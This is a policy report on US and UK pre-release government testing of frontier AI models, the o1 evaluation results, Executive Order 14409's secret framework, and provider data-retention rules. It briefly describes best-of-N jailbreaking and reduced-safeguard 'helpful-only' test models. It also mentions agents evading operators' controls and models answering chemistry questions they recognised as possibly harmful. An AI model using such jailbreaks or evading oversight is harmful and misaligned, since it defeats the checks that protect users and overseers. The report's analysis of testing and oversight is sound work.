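# Pre-deployment government access to frontier AI models and limits on provider data retention

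## Government testing and data retention: the basic terms

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers let government bodies test their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, before release. Developers grant this pre-deployment access under voluntary agreements. The main testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They look for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer systems.

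Data retention is a separate practice that begins once a model is on sale. Customers send prompts to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the provider may store a copy of the prompts and outputs for a while to catch misuse. Organisations that handle medical or financial records often don't want any copy kept. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began requiring that copies be kept for its most capable models. In August its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a different approach, in which automated systems look for misuse but OpenAI's staff cannot read the content.

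Testing and retention involve different data and mostly different people, but they share a difficulty. Finding out what a powerful model can do, or what its users are doing with it, requires keeping records, and records kept for safety are also useful for other purposes.

### What a government tester does

At its simplest, testing means sending a model many prompts and tasks in a dangerous field and scoring the outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests across several "security-critical domains", including cyber capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the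 internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and may let the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals. The tester can work through a remote connection or on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the model.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it was released in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

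A tester may also ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A released model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it usually runs with safety classifiers, which are automated systems that judge whether a prompt, an output or a series of them shows misuse. If a tester asks the release version to write an attack on a piece of software and it refuses, the tester learns only that the refusal works on that wording. The model may still be able to write the attack, and someone may later find a wording that gets through. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a test that misses a dangerous capability the model has.

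One remedy is to test the model without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which therefore refuses nothing. It should do at least as well as the release version on harmless subjects. Developers often train for refusal and other goals at the same time, however, so an earlier version without safeguards may not exist. The developer then has to build a "helpful-only model" for the test. The developer can also switch off the classifiers.

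In the United States, developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

A reduced-safeguard version can itself be misused. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. They think developers can probably contain such risks with technical, legal and physical controls, such as temporary accounts and logs of who did what. Testing this version estimates what the model could do if every safeguard failed, which differs from the risk an ordinary user poses at release. To judge the safeguards themselves, a tester also needs the release version.

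### The model, the test record and customer content

Public argument about "access" and "data" tends to run together three things that different parties hold.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer normally keeps on servers it controls. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would like to have the weights. A government tester usually gets the right to query the model, and perhaps to inspect it, without getting a copy.

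The test record consists of the prompts, outputs, scores and notes that a test produces. The tester normally holds the scores and notes. If the prompts ran on the developer's servers, the developer can keep the prompts and outputs as well, unless the two have agreed otherwise. The record can be sensitive because it may contain the exact phrasing that got past a classifier, or a correct answer to a question about a pathogen. Charnock and colleagues warn that such details could aid misuse if they leaked. The developer wants the record to repair its safeguards. Other agencies may want it too, and NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. Outside researchers may also want it so they can check a company's safety claims independently.

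Customer content is the prompts customers send to a model and the outputs they receive. It might include a draft contract, a patient's notes or unreleased source code. The provider usually holds this content, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, two services that resell Claude, retained data stays with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The provider's safety staff want this material, and its training teams may want it too. Litigants, police or thieves may also seek it.

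Testing a model before release gives a government no customer content, because the model has no ordinary customers yet. A provider's stored customer prompts are of little use for judging what a model can do with its safeguards off.

### The life of an API request

Business customers mostly use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. For example, a bank's software might send the model a block of code with a request to find the bug.

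In the first stage, safety classifiers can check the prompt before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the bank. These checks happen in real time and require no archive. The answer then goes back to the bank, usually within seconds or minutes.

OpenAI's *Your data* distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps to enforce its usage rules, hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. "Application state" is whatever a feature must save to work, such as a conversation that the customer wants to resume.

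The last stage is deletion, and here the two stores part company. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. A saved conversation stays until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's ordinary rule for the API is similar. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives automatic deletion within 30 days, but if a classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. (Anthropic's developer documentation also states that it does not retain conversation content "by default", which is hard to square with this. The same documentation labels 30-day retention the "standard" setting, so 30 days is the safer reading.)

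Providers have a reason to store requests even after a classifier has checked them, because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each attempt may look like an isolated oddity, and the attack is recognizable only from the series. Cross-request detection, the analysis of many requests together, therefore requires stored requests.

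### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store customer content after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. Both companies require customers to get approval for it. In the bank's case, the classifiers and the model still run and the provider returns the answer, but it does not write the prompt or the answer to its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI also overrides any instruction in the request to save the response.

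Real-time checks continue under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the existing safety systems compatible with ZDR judge each interaction individually. The provider therefore mainly loses the ability to look for patterns across a customer's requests, and most of the dispute over retention in 2026 concerns that loss.

Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still allow providers to keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and it may hold the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI retains images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. It also reserves the right to withdraw a model from ordinary ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent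 severe risks. It may then keep and read flagged content. Some features cannot work without storage. For instance, ZDR does not cover files that customers upload through Anthropic's Files API.

Consumer accounts have different terms because people expect to be able to return to their old chats. Anthropic's users can delete a chat at any time, and the company then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*). If the user has allowed training, de-identified copies may stay in the training pipeline for up to five years. ChatGPT users can also delete conversations and choose whether OpenAI may use them to improve its models (*Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*). The table lists Anthropic's general terms for models outside its special retention rule.

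| | Consumer account | Ordinary business API account | ZDR account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged prompts and outputs | Stay in the account; gone from back-end systems within 30 days of the user deleting them | Deleted within 30 days | Not stored after the response |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier results | Up to 7 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if flagged | Kept; no separate period stated |
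| Use in training | If the user allows it | Only with the customer's express permission | Only with the customer's express permission |

The rows for flagged material barely differ, so ZDR may protect less than its name suggests for a customer whose work a classifier flags, such as a security firm that studies malicious code.

### Secondary use, and what stands in its way

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the holder kept it. Under Anthropic's published terms, for example, a chat kept so that the user can return to it can also be used to train a later model if the user has agreed. Anthropic can anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics where the contract permits, and may then keep it for longer. It may also keep a consumer's chats to resolve a dispute. Such uses need not be improper. Permission makes a secondary use legitimate,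 but it is still secondary, and a customer who accepted storage for safety may not have expected it.

A provider can rule out secondary use of data by promising not to engage in it or by making it impossible. For the data it retains from its most capable models, Anthropic relies mostly on a promise, backed by access restrictions and logging. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in some circumstances, such as after a classifier raises a flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. The log should deter snooping and expose any that occurs, but secondary use remains possible because Anthropic still holds text that some of its staff can open.

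OpenAI's August proposal includes an option of the second kind. OpenAI would store the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its personnel would have no copy of the keys, so they could not read the text to reuse it, even if company policy allowed them to. Automated systems would still have to process the content to look for misuse, so the protection depends on nobody else accessing it during processing.

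Deletion is a preventive measure, because nobody can train on a file that no longer exists or hand it to a court. But a customer cannot watch a provider delete data, so the customer has to treat zero data retention (ZDR) as a promise and decide how far to trust it or what audit to ask for.

### Two sets of 30 days, and two meanings of "covered"

Two unrelated 30-day periods recur in this subject. The first applies before a model's release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as allowing developers to volunteer to give the US government 30 days to examine a new system before they release it to "other trusted partners". "Trusted partner" usually means an organisation that gets a model before general release, though Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and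 Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define the phrase. The second period applies to customer content after release. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days, whereas the ordinary API terms set 30 days as the maximum.

"Covered frontier model" is the government's term. Under the executive order, agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency must develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold for the designation, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Because the benchmark is classified, Latham & Watkins expects developers will need to ask the government whether a model qualifies.

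"Covered Model", with capitals, is Anthropic's label. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Claude models that are substantially more capable and create elevated risk if misused. The relevant abilities include software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. In November 2026 the public list had six entries: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and the same versions of Claude Fable, which are on general sale. A model could carry the government's designation, Anthropic's, or both. The government's designation affects who may examine the model before release, and Anthropic's affects how long the company keeps what customers type into it.

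## The US testing agreements with CAISI

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's summary in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

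### From two agreements to five

In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce to bring in specialists from other parts of government. It is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the National Institutes of Health (NIH)
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
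- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories.

Their remit ranges from nuclear, chemical and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Members help develop tests, assess risks jointly and take part in red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were involved.

The testing programme continued under the new administration, but with a different stated purpose. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers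 and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate rival countries' AI systems, including for back doors, and argue against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, took the new name as a sign that the government now put innovation, speed and global competitiveness ahead of long-term risk reduction and public accountability. He looks too pessimistic about testing, since CAISI went on to sign agreements with more developers, but his worry about public accountability has proved more justified.

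On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms that these were the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not list the terms that changed, but Lutnick's 2025 statement assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, whereas the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings. NIST now gives the agreements the further purpose of helping the government understand the state of international AI competition.

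CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement and would average about two a month over the 20 months since the first memoranda. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and NIST did not break the total down by developer or timing. The count is good evidence that CAISI was busy, but it doesn't show whether a particular model was tested before release.

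### How a test proceeds

NIST has described the agreements but has not reproduced their text. The fullest public account of a test under them is a technical report from December 2024, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their joint examination of o1, then OpenAI's latest model. The report gives enough detail to reconstruct most stages of the procedure.

The institutes say they had access to o1 for a limited period before its release, but they do not say how long. Their software sent prompts to the model and read its outputs through an API, so the weights probably stayed on OpenAI's servers.

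**Safeguards.** The institutes tested a version without the full set of mitigations planned for the public release. It was not necessarily a helpful-only model and may well have refused some requests. Developers have since often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, but there is no public record of who decides which safeguards to remove or whether CAISI can require their removal.

For many tasks, the institutes ran o1 as an agent, with software that let it use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. At each step, the software sent o1 the task, a description of its tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The software then turned o1's output into a command and ran it inside an isolated virtual computer.

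Staff first ran o1 on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in their own set-up that might be holding the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the environment, ran the full set, returned to the practice set to address the remaining faults, and then ran everything again. They repeated the process because o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so a low score might otherwise have reflected a poor set-up rather than the model's ability.

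**Other agencies.** Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Specialists from NIH and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. All of these agencies had belonged to the TRAINS taskforce from the start, so they probably joined the testing through it, although the institutes credit the agencies and not the taskforce. For the 2026 agreements, NIST explicitly says that these evaluators give regular feedback through TRAINS.

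NIST says the agreements support testing in classified settings but gives no example. A likely use is a test whose questions or correct answers are secret, such as one about weapons design, which officials could not send to a company's ordinary servers. That would require either a copy of the model or a protected connection inside a secure facility, and NIST has not said which it uses.

**Feedback and later tests.** The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before it released o1. Developers decide whether to make changes in response to such feedback, and NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements" in its 2026 announcement. Both the 2024 and the 2026 agreements also provide for testing after release, which is useful because, as the institutes warned, an updated version of o1 might produce different results. It is unclear whether CAISI routinely checks that a developer's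 fixes have worked.

### What the o1 test found

The institutes compared o1 with two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and with two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which were already on the market. A new model that does no better than these adds little to what a would-be attacker can already get.

The US institute's main cyber test was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from public hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. Every model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. In the headline score, a challenge counts as solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked and can keep trying until one does.

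UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and sorted them by required skill level. The table gives the scores from the full report and from the shorter summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved in at least one of ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybench, average over single attempts | US | 35% | 30% |
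| Hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46% in the full report, 36% in the summary | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

On the apprentice-level tasks, o1 ties with the best comparison model in the full report but trails it by ten points in the summary. One figure must be a mistake, and a reader who sees only the summary would think less of the model.

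Cybench was the only test on which o1 clearly led. It solved 18 of 40 challenges (45%), against 14 (35%) for the best comparison model. The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a score like this, but all the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved. It also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The lead is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, though it depends on a handful of challenges of one kind.

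Only the American biology results are public, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models. It did better when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A model tested without tools can therefore look less capable than it will be in practice.

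The institutes had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they thought the results might understate what o1 could do. They also warned against reading the findings as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release. The summary appeared on 18 December, thirteen days after o1 went on sale.

OpenAI reported in its system card for o1, the safety document released with the model, that both institutes had evaluated a version of it, but did not include their results. NIST's summary does not list any changes OpenAI made in response. OpenAI had the findings in time to act on them, but neither document shows whether it did or whether the testing made o1 safer.

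### CAISI after May 2026

The White House began to restrict CAISI soon after the number of agreements grew to five. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. They also told it to take down the May announcement of the new agreements. Both claims come from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. According to the same people, CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

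CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

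By 8 November CAISI still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

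CAISI has continued to do some public work. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. Later that month the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

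CAISI still contributes to guidance and new tests, but it no longer publishes assessments of named models, as it did for o1. UK AISI still publishes such results, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

### What the agreements lack

NIST's descriptions of the agreements include no power for CAISI to delay a release. If a test found something alarming, CAISI could tell the developer and other agencies, and the developer would decide how to respond.

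The government has stronger tools outside CAISI. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model therefore knows that another part of the government may be able to take its product off the market.

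The descriptions also do not mention a duty to publish, which is why an instruction from White House officials was enough to stop the reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, but outsiders had no term in the agreements to cite.

CAISI also lacks a permanent basis in statute, so a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its mission with a press statement, or close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days of enactment. A centre created by statute would be harder for an administration to abolish, but it would still depend on Congress for money and on the administration for its director.

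The November 2026 elections somewhat improved the prospects for any such law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which it thinks would be pretty hard to get for strong rules. A bill that only established CAISI in law would impose nothing on developers, so it might attract less opposition.

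### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The main argument for voluntary testing is that a good test depends on help that is difficult to compel. A law can order a company to provide access to a model, but it is much harder to write one that obliges the company to provide a useful version early enough, switch off the right safeguards and explain why the model keeps failing to call its tools. A developer that saw the tester as an opponent could comply with the law and still give the tester very little help. Voluntary terms are also quicker to change than a statute, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

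Analysts quoted in the Wall Street Journal report thought companies might rethink how they release models if they feared security officials would slow them down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could delay deployment and hinder innovation.

The record partly supports this case. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through a change of administration and a renegotiation, and three more developers signed up. OpenAI has also asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. But CAISI offers free expertise and cannot block a launch, so OpenAI's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how it would behave under a stricter regime.

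The agreements are not binding, so a developer can withdraw from them. It could also stay in but hold back a particular model, or offer access only days before launch. Developers will be most tempted to do this when a test is most likely to find a problem that is expensive to fix, which is also when the public most needs the test. The agreements announced in 2024 and 2026 cover five developers in total and do not apply to companies that have not signed.

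OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI concludes that the industry needs shared standards, which is not the same as asking for compulsory government tests. But the same reasoning applies to testing. If one company waits for CAISI's results and fixes the problems they reveal while a rival skips the process, the careful company loses time and the rival gains customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone.

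Compulsory testing need not include a power to block releases, though much of this disagreement depends on the assumption that it would. Congress could require developers above some level of capability to give CAISI access for a fixed period, but leave the decision to release with them. Developers could then not withdraw from testing, or avoid it by never signing an agreement, and they would have less reason to treat CAISI as an enemy than if it could block releases. The requirement would not secure the informal help that good tests depend on, and developers might still worry about what other agencies would do with the findings.

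On the evidence up to December 2026, the government has been less reliable than the developers. No developer is known to have left its agreement, but the administration removed one director within days, lost the next within months and stopped the public reports. Requiring developers to take part would not have prevented any of this. A statute that secured CAISI's existence and required it to publish would address these failures, and access could remain voluntary.

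## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its newest testing agreements. The order directs federal agencies to design a second voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to a model, and it puts the security agencies in charge. It does not mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent body, NIST, only as one of the offices that the lead agencies must consult.

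### How 90 days became 30

The order grew largely out of alarm about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic had given the model to a restricted group of organisations, and it found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Around the end of the month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director called in technology companies and trade groups to discuss what such models meant for security. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported. The administration had previously favoured rapid innovation without guardrails, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier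 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called its new approach "a sharp change".

In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft would have required vetting before release. A later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump declined to sign that draft in May, and the version he signed in June gave the government up to 30 days.

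Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 as the most significant change in the final version, and as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. But if the reports of a compulsory draft are right, making the review voluntary mattered more, because developers can now decline it whatever its length.

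Thirty days is still a useful amount of time, at about 21 working days compared with 20 in the European Union's code of practice. But it is the maximum under the order, so a developer that offered the government five days would also comply.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order contains all its provisions on frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to carry them out. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order in full.

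The classified benchmark for covered frontier models measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered model. CAISI's tests, by contrast, also cover biology and chemistry. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

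The director of the NSA is responsible for the designation and makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The phrase probably covers both the general threshold and the decision about a particular model. The NSA is an obvious choice because of its expertise, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in a model that finds security flaws.

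The order leaves the decision with the NSA director. But the White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds like a test companies run on themselves.

The agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access if it does, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model next. Only the agencies have obligations, so a developer that never asks breaks no rule, and the NSA may then have no chance to run its benchmark before the model is released.

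The stated purpose of choosing trusted partners jointly is to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A hospital network or power company with early access could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own systems before attackers get a similar tool. Elsewhere, the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered frontier models where appropriate.

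Early access is also commercially valuable, and according to Mondaq's analysis, the order sets no criteria for selecting partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Tom's Hardware that the provision could allow "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". His concern had some basis, because in March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Anthropic was suing over the label. The White House says in its summary that it does not pick winners and losers.

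Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still pass one, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the order.

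Companies mostly welcomed the order. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praising its "voluntary and phased approach". Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI. OpenAI wanted more, and the same day it published a paper asking for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that compulsory reviews would also favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI.

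### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release "to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than the public release. Many news reports describe the 30 days as running before release, or before public release. The timeline below uses invented dates for a developer that takes the full 30 days and then releases its model in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
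| 1 March 2027 | The developer asks about its unfinished model, and the NSA director designates it a covered frontier model |
| 1 April 2027 | The government gets access |
| 1 May 2027 | The first trusted partners get the model, and the 30-day window closes |
| 1 July 2027 | The model goes on general sale |

In this example, officials get the model 30 days before any partner and 91 days before the public. If the 30-day window ended at general sale instead, they would first see the model on 1 June, a month after partners had started using it. Outside organisations would then already have the model, along with any serious flaw in it.

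Partners can have access to a class of model long before the public does. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, but did not make a model of that class generally available until June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with extra guardrails.

The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner, but the order does not specify whether officials must give up access when the next partners get it. It also does not address a developer that skips the partner stage and sells to everyone at once. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would then run before the public release, though a developer could argue that the clause did not apply.

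### The conditions on the government's access

The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The phrase is hard to parse, but it most naturally reads as allowing protection, use and nondisclosure requirements for each of the four subjects (confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property). On that reading, there could be rules on protecting, using and disclosing whatever the developer hands over.

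On that reading, the clause could limit the government in several ways. Confidentiality rules could restrict which officials see the model and the findings. Cybersecurity rules could specify where the model runs and how officials connect to it. Insider-risk rules would apply to the government's own staff and contractors, who might have to pass vetting and have their activity logged. Intellectual-property rules could forbid officials from copying the weights or passing a developer's methods to a rival that also works for the government.

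"Use" could be the most valuable word in the list, because it could tie access to a purpose. Without such a limit, the NSA might test a model for dangerous hacking skills and then use those skills against a foreign network. Officials might also pass a finding to colleagues who handle export controls or government contracts. A rule on use could prohibit these secondary uses or require the developer's consent.

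No one outside the process knows whether any rule does so. The order requires only "appropriate" conditions and leaves the details to the framework. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer that wanted a remedy would need a separate contract. The clause requiring the conditions concerns access to models and sets no retention period or deletion date for the test record.

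These provisions do not protect a provider's customers, and the order does not address whether or for how long a provider may keep customer content. Anthropic's retention rule and OpenAI's alternative to it are company policies, which the order neither requires nor restricts. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Stored prompts could be evidence in such cases, but the section does not require providers to store them.

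### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" but gave no details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) first reported this, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) confirmed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they had not seen the details of the finished version before officials briefed the industry on 4 August.

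Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended that briefing. She describes the document under review as a current draft and was unsure whether it was final, so "complete" may have been an overstatement. Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* adds that the same officials planned a public event later in the month to promote it.

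The order did not require this secrecy. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). When asked about that, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order did not require publication either (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

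Critics came from different political directions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden. By contrast, AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, based on what had leaked, the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published.

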